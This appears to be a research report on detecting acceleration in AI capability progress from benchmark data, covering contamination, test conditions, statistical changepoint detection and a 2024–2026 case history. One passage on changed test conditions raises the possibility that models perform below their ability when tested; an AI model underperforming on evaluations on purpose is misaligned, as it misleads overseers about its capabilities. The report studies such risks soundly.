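Companies can raise a score by training on material that resembles the test, and models sometimes learn leaked test items by accident. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software, was long one of the most widely quoted coding benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Exposure to the problems raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the results. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also links to a note saying that projects would not merge many of the code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests.

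Suppose a model that would otherwise score 50% on a benchmark has memorised the answers to a fifth of the tasks, and so scores 60%. By a rough calculation, on a benchmark with a steep slope like ARC-AGI's, the extra ten points correspond to about 2 ECI points, or seven weeks of progress. On one with a shallow slope like WeirdML's, they correspond to about 5 ECI points, or more than four months. One contaminated benchmark among several would move the index less than this, but many could become contaminated at the same time if companies change how they collect training data.

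Benchmark leaks mostly cause false alarms, because they make new models look better than they are. They can also hide a later acceleration. When monitors replace a leaked benchmark with a fresh one, models lose the undeserved part of their scores, which can offset some real improvement.

### Changed test conditions

An AI agent's score depends on the model, the software that lets it use tools, and inference compute, which is the computing power it uses while working on a task. Better tools and more inference compute are real progress if ordinary users also benefit from them. But they introduce error when testers change the conditions partway through a trend or when test conditions differ from those in ordinary use.

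In January 2026, METR switched from its own testing software to the UK AI Security Institute's. On identical tasks, the estimated time horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes for o3 and rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR found a statistically significant difference for only two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, both of which did better with the old software. Most of the revision to the doubling time therefore came from the new tasks and from chance.

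The tools that customers use may matter more. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from the spring of 2026, argues that much of the practical improvement between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that METR missed this improvement because it doesn't test those tools. The claim that METR doesn't test them is at least out of date. METR's description of its method lists both among the tools it chooses from, and in February 2026 it published a note on measuring time horizons with them. But a monitor that tests every model with the same simple tools will still miss an acceleration that comes from better ones.

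The limit on inference compute can cause either error. If testers raise it for new models without repeating the old tests, the extra compute will make the trend jump. If they keep it fixed, scores will understate the ability of newer models that could make good use of more compute. Models might also perform below their ability when tested, which would hide an acceleration if newer models did it more. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

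### Narrow coverage

Most of the measures that can track a trend over several years concern mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the 2024 speed-up may therefore not extend to other fields. Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, and a computer can check a proof or a program automatically. Skills that are harder to check this way may not have improved as quickly.

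METR's November update covered some of the missing skills. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but designing a good test is ordinary work for an AI researcher. Newsroom America mentions choosing a research direction as another skill that is hard to train in this way.

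Narrow coverage can therefore cause benchmarks to overstate or understate the pace of progress. Rapid improvement in mathematics and code may look like an acceleration of AI in general. If models suddenly became good at research judgement, existing benchmarks might show little change until the improvement had led to better models.

### How large the gap with real work is

Critics have used companies' internal data to argue that benchmarks badly misstate AI's usefulness. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at an 80% success rate. Converting ECI scores into time horizons gave 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September 2026. This was 133 times the horizon Naam derived from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes).

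The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the range in which METR considered its measurements reliable, and it describes the best model available anywhere. When Naam instead used the ECI scores of the models behind each company's internal data, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. About three quarters of the headline gap therefore comes from the choice of model.

OpenAI's own figures look better at lower standards of reliability. Its second *Research acceleration* report, of November 2026, describes its agents' performance as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If success falls with task length along METR's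 usual curve, 46% at three hours and 80% at 12 minutes imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's figure of a working week is then about 18 times OpenAI's internal horizon, still a large gap but far smaller than 133 times.

OpenAI's first report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This differs so much from a horizon of 12 minutes because the two descriptions apply different standards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, so the true success rates could be lower.

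Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives Naam more general support. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. This finding is about the speed of research, so it neither confirms nor refutes a nine-minute horizon.

Part of the gap may also come from the tasks. Naam's article addresses the objection that some tasks may be impossible. Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes when every task is possible. If 15% of its tasks were impossible for anyone, perhaps because a file was missing, it would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall to 7.5 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only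 to 84 minutes. The 50% horizon would then be about eleven times the 80% horizon, roughly the ratio that OpenAI's figures imply. A mix of work that AI does well and work that it does badly could produce the same ratio, so the ratio doesn't prove that any of the tasks are impossible.

METR times people who are new to a project, but a company's own researchers already know their projects and would finish the same job faster. METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Work that earns a passing score is therefore often unfinished.

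Epoch AI tested this directly in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), using tasks from its own staff's work. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI's staff set the standard and graded the work by hand, so the results reflect one employer's expectations.

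Whatever the gap between benchmarks and paid work, AI's ability to do paid work has clearly been growing fast. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

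If the frontier had gained a steady 14 ECI points a year, the score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope would have risen from 2.5% to about 38% over the same 13 months. The rise therefore doesn't show that progress accelerated, because the start of an S-curve looks much the same here as a real acceleration would.

### Whether a wrong level matters

A monitor looks for a change in slope, so a large gap is tolerable if it is predictable. The following example gives the pace before and after some date, in doublings of the time horizon per year.

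| Gap between benchmarks and real work | Benchmark pace | Real-work pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3, then 6 | 3, then 6 | Correct alarm |
| Widens steadily throughout | 3, then 6 | 1, then 4 | Correct alarm, wrong size |
| Begins to widen | 3, then 6 | 3, then 3 | False alarm |
| Stops widening | 3, then 3 | 1, then 3 | Missed acceleration |

A 133-fold gap would be harmless in the first case, but a much smaller gap could cause a false alarm in the third.

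Some evidence suggests that METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the human completion times behind the estimates. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. ErnestScribbler could not test, with the data available, whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would underestimate the growth of the horizon.

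This check covers errors in timing people, not whether benchmark tasks resemble real work. Naam argues that benchmarks and real work differ in slope as well as in level, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. For a monitor, this is a more serious objection than the ratio of 133. But an alarm would be false only if the gap had just begun to widen, and four months of data can't show whether it had or whether it had been widening all along. OpenAI's researchers were also giving their agents more complex work during 2026. If tasks of the same length became harder, the internal horizon would understate how much the agents had improved.

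GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the ECI, but when Epoch AI tested them on its staff's tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. So the gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work differs between companies. If the lead on the index passes from one company to another, the frontier's real ability may rise by more or less than the index, even if every benchmark score is correct.

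The level does matter for judging how close AI is to doing research without people. A doubling of the pace would leave much less time if agents could already reliably do a week's work than if they still needed help after 12 minutes.

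## How a change of pace is detected, and how often the alarm is false

Even if every benchmark score were accurate, some frontier models would score a little above the trend line and others a little below it, so two or three strong models in a row can look like the start of an acceleration. A detector is a rule for deciding when recent models have risen far enough above the old trend to justify an alarm. There have been too few real accelerations to test such a rule on, and nobody knows exactly when they began. Ho and colleagues therefore tested theirs on simulated histories in which they set the pace of progress themselves.

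### A detector tested on simulated histories

Each simulation runs as follows, with the example settings from the paper's appendix:

1. The computer draws a capability trend that rises steadily and then suddenly speeds up by a chosen factor, for instance at the start of 2027. It places 600 models at random dates over ten years, each slightly above or below the trend.
2. It creates 30 benchmarks whose difficulty keeps rising at the old pace throughout.
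3. It gives each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, using the S-curve that links capability and difficulty to scores, and discards any score below 5% or above 95%.
4. From the scores alone, it estimates the capability of each model again, as it would with real data.
5. It fits two joined straight lines to the frontier models and lets the breakpoint fall wherever the fit is best.
6. It divides the slope after the breakpoint by the slope before it, and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Ho and colleagues use a threshold of 2.

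When noise was moderate and all models sped up together, the detector flagged a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected this delay most. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times the baseline. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration made little difference.

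Ho and colleagues also ran the detector on histories in which the pace never changed. It raised a false alarm in 38% of them on average, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

The simulated data are less noisy and more plentiful than a real monitor's. The baseline scatter is 0.05 capability units, or about 1.2 ECI points, roughly a month of progress. The published interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points from measurement alone. The simulation also has 60 models a year, all close to the trend. Epoch AI reports that only four models set new highs on the real index between September 2024 and April 2025.

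The scatter in the simulation follows a normal distribution. Ho and colleagues checked this assumption against their real data with four statistical tests, and three rejected it. If unusually strong or weak models are more common than a normal distribution predicts, false alarms could be more frequent in practice than in the simulation.

The exact settings behind the results are uncertain because the main text and the appendix disagree. The main text describes cases in which 25% of models accelerate and lists speed-ups of 2, 4 and 8 times, while the appendix gives 10% and lists speed-ups of 2.5 and 5 times. The appendix's example of 3.5 units over ten years implies a pace of 0.35 a year, but the surrounding text gives 0.55. The appendix also lacks the detailed analysis of false positives that the main text cites. The 38% is therefore best read as a rough guide. Ho and colleagues call the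 method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest borrowing better ones from statistics.

### Why steady progress sets off so many alarms

One weakness is that the detector compares two slopes without accounting for their uncertainty. Suppose companies release eight frontier models a year, their scores scatter around the trend by 3 ECI points, and the pace is a steady 14 points a year. A slope estimated from three months of releases then has a standard error of about 15 points a year, so the pace would appear to have doubled about one time in six by chance.

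The free breakpoint makes this worse. The computer tries many dates and keeps the one at which the trend bends most convincingly, so it has many chances to find a bend that isn't there. Fang and Siegmund (2020), in *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals*, derived a general formula for the cost of such a search. For two joined lines with independent, normally distributed scatter, it works out as

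$$P(\text{false alarm})\lesssim 2\big(1-\Phi(z)\big)+\frac{\sqrt3}{2\pi}\,e^{-z^2/2}\,\ln\frac{t_1(1-t_0)}{t_0(1-t_1)}.$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard errors the detector requires, $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and the search runs from a fraction $t_0$ of the way through the record to a fraction $t_1$. The first term is the chance of a false alarm when the date of the change is fixed in advance, and the second is what searching for the date adds to that chance. At $z=2$ the first term is 4.6%, and searching the middle 80% of the record raises the total to as much as 21%. Requiring 2.6 standard errors instead of 2 would bring the total back to about 5%.

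Searching closer to the ends of the record is even less reliable, because a breakpoint near the end leaves only a few models to determine the new slope. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures AI systems' taste in choosing experiments, limits this problem with a different detector, a "Chow scan" that tries every model's release date with at least three models on each side. It fits separate lines before and after each date, then picks the date where the two lines improve most on a single line. The two lines don't have to meet, so the scan can also detect a jump. Because it picks the best of many dates, the result still needs a stricter test than a date chosen beforehand would. Epoch AI has also used a method without a ratio threshold, which compares how well several candidate curves predict data held back from the fit.

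Even when a bend is real, its date can be very uncertain. Fang and Siegmund analysed average temperatures in central England since 1659 and found overwhelming evidence of a change in slope. Their best estimate of its date was 1969, but the 95% confidence region ran from 1895 to 1990. Evidence for a change of slope is spread over a long stretch on either side, whereas a sudden change of level shows up in the observations right next to it. A monitor that reports a breakpoint in a particular month should therefore also give a range.

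These calculations assume that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the previous model's. In practice, several successive models may share a training method that happens to suit the tests, which produces runs of high scores. Fang and Siegmund show how to correct for such dependence, but also that the correction can hide a real change, because the change makes the data look more dependent than they are.

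### What an alarm is worth

A false-positive rate of 38% doesn't mean that an alarm is right 62% of the time. That depends on how likely an acceleration was to begin with. If $p$ is the probability of an acceleration before the alarm, $d$ the share of real accelerations that the detector catches and $f$ the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{acceleration}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

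If 10% of periods contain an acceleration ($p$) and the detector catches 90% of accelerations ($d$), then out of 1,000 periods, 100 would contain an acceleration and the detector would catch 90 of them. It would also raise 342 false alarms in the other 900 periods. Of the 432 alarms, 90 would be real, or about 21%. The 90% catch rate is a guess, because Ho and colleagues report how quickly their detector works but not what share of accelerations it catches.

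| False-positive rate | Probability after an alarm, starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 73% |
| 38% | 21% | 50% |
| 54% | 16% | 42% |

An alarm at the average false-positive rate multiplies the odds of an acceleration by about 2.4. That is real evidence, but not enough to settle a disagreement. A sceptic who thought an acceleration 5% likely should move to 11%, and someone who started at 50% should move to 70%. Whether a 21% chance of an acceleration is high enough to act on depends on the consequences of acting on a false alarm.

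The absence of an alarm can be more informative than an alarm. Under the same assumptions, the probability of an acceleration falls from 10% to under 2% if the detector raises no alarm. This relies heavily on the guess that the detector catches 90% of accelerations. If it caught only half, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability only to 8%, and an alarm would raise it only to 13%.

A second alarm from independent evidence would multiply the odds by 2.4 again, raising the probability from 21% to 38%. A second alarm a month later from nearly the same data would raise it much less, because a lucky run of strong models that could have caused the first alarm would still be in the data.

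### How long detection takes

The detection delay depends on how much the pace changes, how widely models scatter around the trend, and when they are released. Suppose the monitor knows the old trend exactly, and the new line starts from it at a known date. If the old pace is $b$ points a year and the new pace is $k$ times as fast, a model released $t$ years after the change should lie $(k-1)bt$ points above the old trend. If the models scatter by $\sigma$ points, the standard error of the estimated extra slope is $\sigma/\sqrt{\sum t^2}$.

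With $r$ frontier releases a year, the monitor has $rT$ models after $T$ years. If their dates are evenly spread, $\sum t^2$ is about $rT^3/3$. The extra slope $(k-1)b$ reaches $z$ standard errors when

$$(k-1)b=\frac{z\sigma\sqrt3}{\sqrt r\,T^{3/2}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\approx\left(\frac{z\sigma\sqrt3}{(k-1)\,b\sqrt r}\right)^{2/3}.$$

If the pace doubles from 14 points a year, with a scatter of 3 points, eight releases a year and a threshold of $z=2$, the detection time $T$ is 0.41 years, or about five months. The inputs are illustrative but close to the ECI's values.

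The calculation assumes that there was no jump. If the new line can also start above or below the old trend, the monitor has to estimate its level as well as its slope to tell an acceleration from a jump. This replaces $\sqrt3$ with $\sqrt{12}$ and adds three months to the delay, which rises to about eight months.

| Change to the example | Months, no jump possible | Months, jump possible |
|---|---|---|
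| None | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Scatter of 1.5 points instead of 3 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 16 releases a year instead of 8 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Pace triples instead of doubling | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Pace rises by only half | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Three standard errors instead of two | 6.4 | 10.2 |

Halving the scatter helps more than doubling the number of models. A monitor with a limited budget might therefore gain more from testing each frontier model on more benchmarks than from adding models. More tests reduce only the scatter that comes from measurement, not the scatter from real differences between models.

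*Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) studies how to detect from sensor readings that an aircraft engine has begun to wear out. For a single sensor, its approximate formula for the detection delay has the same form as the one above.

The formula also fits some of the simulation results. An eightfold rise in noise should lengthen the delay by a factor of $8^{2/3}$, which is 4, and Ho and colleagues found 4.1. With the simulation's scatter and number of models, and a pace of 0.55 units, the formula predicts a delay of about six weeks, or ten if a jump is possible, which is not far from the reported two to three months. The detector is therefore fast in the simulation in large part because the data are plentiful and precise.

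The results fit less well for larger accelerations. A fourfold speed-up should take less than half as long to detect as a doubling, yet the simulated delays were nearly the same. The detector may need a few models after the breakpoint, however steeply scores rise. Noisy early estimates may also often exceed a ratio of 2 by chance, in which case some of the quick detections were luck.

Five months is also optimistic. The extra slope is expected to equal two standard errors at that point, so the detector has only about an even chance of having raised the alarm. A 90% chance takes nearly seven months. The five-month figure also assumes that the breakpoint is known. If the monitor has to search for it, and therefore requires 2.6 standard errors, a 90% chance takes nearly eight months, or twelve if a jump is possible.

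A gradual acceleration would take longer to notice than a sudden one. Epoch AI acknowledges that its single breakpoint is a simple case and that real accelerations might be more gradual. Suppose the pace climbs steadily from 14 points a year to 28 over two years. The gap from the old trend then grows with the square of time, so it is tiny at first. Even a test designed for this pattern would need about 14 months to reach two standard errors, and by then the pace would be about 22 points a year. If AI automates research one task at a time, a gradual acceleration may be the more realistic case.

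### Testing after every new model

A monitor has to decide again each time a new model appears. Statisticians call this sequential testing, and it is one of the improvements that Ho and colleagues suggest in general terms. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, define it as

$$W_n=\max\big(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ell(X_n)\big),\qquad \ell(x)=\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

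The term $\ell(X_n)$ compares how likely the newest observation is after a change ($f_1$) and without one ($f_0$). It is negative on average before the change and positive afterwards. The sum therefore stays near zero until the change and then climbs, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold. Adding up the terms lets the method combine observations that would be weak evidence individually, and the reset to zero keeps old observations from masking a recent change.

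A simpler version uses deviations from the old trend. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives the rule $C_n=\max(0,\,C_{n-1}+y_n-a)$, where $y_n$ is the newest deviation in units of the usual scatter. The allowance $a$ is normally half the shift the user wants to detect. The next table applies the rule with $a=0.5$ to the same doubling of the pace, and assumes every model falls exactly on the new trend.

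| Release after the change | Month | Points above the old trend | Deviation ($y_n$) | Running sum ($C_n$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 2nd | 3 | 3.5 | 1.17 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 5.25 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 4th | 6 | 7 | 2.33 | 3.83 |

A threshold of 2 gives an alarm at the third release, after four and a half months. A threshold of 3.5 gives one at the fourth, six weeks later. The average time to a false alarm is about five years with the lower threshold and 25 years with the higher one, according to a standard approximation that assumes independent, normally distributed scatter around a perfectly known trend.

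Xie and colleagues show the same trade-off in a sequence whose average rises slightly at the 500th observation. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would detect the change sooner, but it raises a false alarm at observation 112. For a sudden change of level, they report that the shortest possible delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms therefore adds about the same delay.

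An accelerating trend moves further from the old line with every release, so a stricter threshold adds even less delay. In the delay formula, raising the threshold from two standard errors to three lengthens the wait by about 30%, while the chance of a false alarm in any single test falls from 2.3% to 0.1%. Cao and colleagues make such a trend easier to detect by giving later observations more weight. They advise against using the gain from each observation to the next, because subtracting two noisy values doubles the variance. In their engine data, a wear trend that was plain in the original readings almost disappeared when they took these differences.

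A false-alarm rate needs a time period. A test with a 5% error rate, repeated after each of 12 releases, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. The tests overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower but hard to calculate. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three common ways to define the rate in continuous monitoring, including the chance of a false alarm by a given date and the chance of one ever happening. The chance by a given date is probably the most useful to a government, which could ask for at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in the next two years. In the CUSUM example, the higher threshold would meet that standard, with a chance of about 8%, but the lower one would not, with a chance of about one in three.

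Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, offer a practical way to set such a threshold. They wanted to detect changes in psychiatric patients' behaviour from daily smartphone data without flooding staff with alerts. Their method simulates many periods in which nothing changes, runs the detector day by day through each one and records the most extreme result. It then sets the threshold at the level that only the permitted share of these periods would cross. In their simulations, the false alarm rate came close to the intended one, while the usual corrections for repeated testing were too strict and missed more real changes. Someone monitoring AI progress could do the same with simulated histories of steady progress, provided that these included realistic runs of strong models and changes of benchmark.

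Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a much less sensitive rule, which raises an alarm when a company's progress between two of its frontier models, released at least three months apart, is at least five times as fast as a fixed baseline. If the baseline is 14 points a year, that means a gain of at least 17.5 points in three months instead of 3.5. With a scatter of 3 points, chance would almost never trigger the rule, but neither would a doubling of the pace. A large jump could trigger it without any lasting change of pace. The rule is therefore better suited to confirming an extreme acceleration than to warning early of a moderate one.

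Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed baseline because, if the monitor keeps updating the old trend with new models, a continuing acceleration raises the baseline too, and the ratio may never reach the threshold. The same reasoning applies to every detector. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* describes this failure in detectors that compare recent data with a moving reference period, where the difference between the two periods vanishes once both lie after the change.

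A fixed baseline is also risky because any error in it accumulates. If the monitor sets the old pace 2 points a year too low, steady progress will exceed the CUSUM allowance after nine months, and the sum will then tend to climb until it sets off an alarm. An error that large is quite possible, since the confidence interval Ho and colleagues give for the pace extends more than 2 points a year in either direction. The monitor can reduce this risk by varying the baseline within its confidence interval in the simulations that set the threshold. That raises the threshold and lengthens the delay, but the stated false-alarm rate then includes the uncertainty about the old pace.

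## What public benchmark data showed from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 speed-up is the best-documented acceleration in the data and the best real case for testing a detector. Ho and colleagues ran their detector on the scores they had collected by late 2025, and it placed the breakpoint in April 2024. Frontier models gained 0.352 units per year before the breakpoint and 0.689 per year after it, a ratio of 1.95. The detector raises an alarm only when the ratio is above 2, so the speed-up narrowly failed to trigger it.

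This near miss shows a problem with the threshold more than with the evidence. When the pace exactly doubles, random error puts the measured ratio below 2 about half the time, however long the monitor waits. A threshold of 1.5 would have detected the 2024 change, but it would also have raised the false-positive rate above 38%.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI tested the speed-up more thoroughly in an April 2026 report. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and one built from WeirdML V2, a coding test.

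| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
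| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ | Rises at a rate that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Rises without limit as the date $t_0$ approaches |

A more flexible curve can usually fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later ones. It then added one more observation, fitted the curves again and repeated this to the end of the record. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves by their average error over the next six months. To test the rankings, it also left out observations in turn and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

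Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of an acceleration. Across those three, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models, so 2024 brought both a jump and an acceleration. The result held when Epoch AI used only record-setting models, when it used only the main releases of three large companies, and when it converted the records into daily values so that frequent releases would not be mistaken for fast progress.

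WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. The test gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change reliably.

Several of the curves with a rising pace did almost as well as the reasoning split, so the study can't show whether the pace rose once in 2024 or has kept rising since. Those two possibilities lead to very different forecasts. The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. By 2026 the researchers knew which models counted as reasoning models and roughly when progress had sped up, but nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before the first ones came out in September 2024.

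### Why the breakpoint comes before reasoning models

If reasoning models caused the speed-up, a breakpoint in April 2024 is five months too early. Ho and colleagues' detector may be the reason. Its two lines have to meet, so it will tend to date a change too early if the change began with a jump. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the pace at 6 ECI points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was already about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. Extending the faster line back to where it meets the slower one gives a date in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

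The individual scores also support another explanation, that progress really did speed up before reasoning models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the index for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus, which replaced it at the top in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points higher. Over the next 12 months, non-reasoning models gained 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5. Their average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with one almost as fast as the reasoning era.

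It is hard to tell whether the flat year was normal. GPT-4 may have been a large jump that rivals needed a year to match, in which case the slow "old trend" was partly a lull. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Data from older models might help settle the question, but Epoch AI warns that ECI estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

### How long it took to notice

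When METR first published its time horizons in March 2025, it raised the possibility of a speed-up. The horizons had been doubling every seven months, but the models of 2024 suggested a doubling time closer to four months. Later studies supported this.

| Published | Source | Speed-up | Months after April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR | 1.75 times (time horizon) | 11 |
| November 2025 | Ho and colleagues | 1.95 times (capability units) | 19 |
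| December 2025 | Epoch AI | 1.9 times (ECI), 1.4 times (time horizon) | 20 |
| April 2026 | Epoch AI | 2 to 3 times, plus a jump | 24 |

These delays can't be fairly compared with the shorter two to three months that the detector needed in simulations, because they include the time it took to develop the measures and write the papers. Nobody was running a live detector in 2024. METR reported the possible change in the same paper that introduced time horizons, and Ho and colleagues had to build their scale before they could look for a bend in it. The delays are five months shorter if the change began with the first reasoning models in September 2024.

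Epoch AI's current scores give a rough idea of what someone tracking benchmarks at the time might have seen. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, about 8 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models and 3.5 points above the top of that line's 90% prediction interval. By the end of February 2025, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also scored above the interval. An observer could have noticed a jump about three months after reasoning models appeared. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because Epoch AI calculated the line and the scores later, with more benchmark results than were available then.

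Recognising a lasting change of pace would have taken longer. The pace rose by about 8 points a year, and six models set records in the first 12 months. With a scatter of 3 points around the trend, the delay formula from the previous section gives a delay of eight months, or thirteen if the monitor has to allow for a jump. The scatter of record-setting models has since fallen to a little over 1 point, which would reduce the delays to about four and seven months. All four figures assume that the monitor knew the old pace, which would have been hard to estimate because only three models had held the record between March 2023 and April 2024, and two of those came out within six weeks of each other.

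Someone competently monitoring benchmarks in real time would therefore probably have reported a jump around the end of 2024 and an acceleration during 2025. METR's tentative notice came not much later, in March 2025. Most of the avoidable delay came after that, while other researchers built the tools to check METR's notice.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A dispute about a possible acceleration followed in the spring of 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners as part of a programme to improve computer security. Alongside the model, it introduced the AECI, its own version of the ECI, which used adapted code from Epoch AI and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic published the results as a plot without the numerical values, so outsiders had to extract them from the plot, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's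 Internal ECI* did.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis from that spring, used the plot to put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153 in February and Mythos Preview at about 161 two months later. Anthropic's models previously took about six months to gain that much. Anthropic also calculated how much the pace changed for two possible breakpoints.

| Breakpoint | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio |
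|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by one model more than doubles the ratio, taking it from below Ho and colleagues' threshold to well above it. The pace of 67.4 points a year also depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and one model isn't enough to distinguish an acceleration from a one-time jump. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card, the technical document released with the model, that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models".

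Mythos Preview looked much more ordinary on Epoch AI's broader index. Epoch AI had not published a score for it, so *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis, estimated the score using three methods.

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores on the ECI's own benchmarks | 160.4 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| A revised set of benchmarks | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
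| Conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |

The benchmark revision mattered because it replaced SWE-bench Verified, the coding test with many faulty problems, with a better test, SWE-bench Pro. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, ten months ahead of the trend. To score that high, it must have passed more than half of the problems whose tests or instructions OpenAI had judged defective, which suggests that it had memorised some answers. On SWE-bench Pro, the model was about three months ahead, but Anthropic itself estimated a high probability of memorisation there too.

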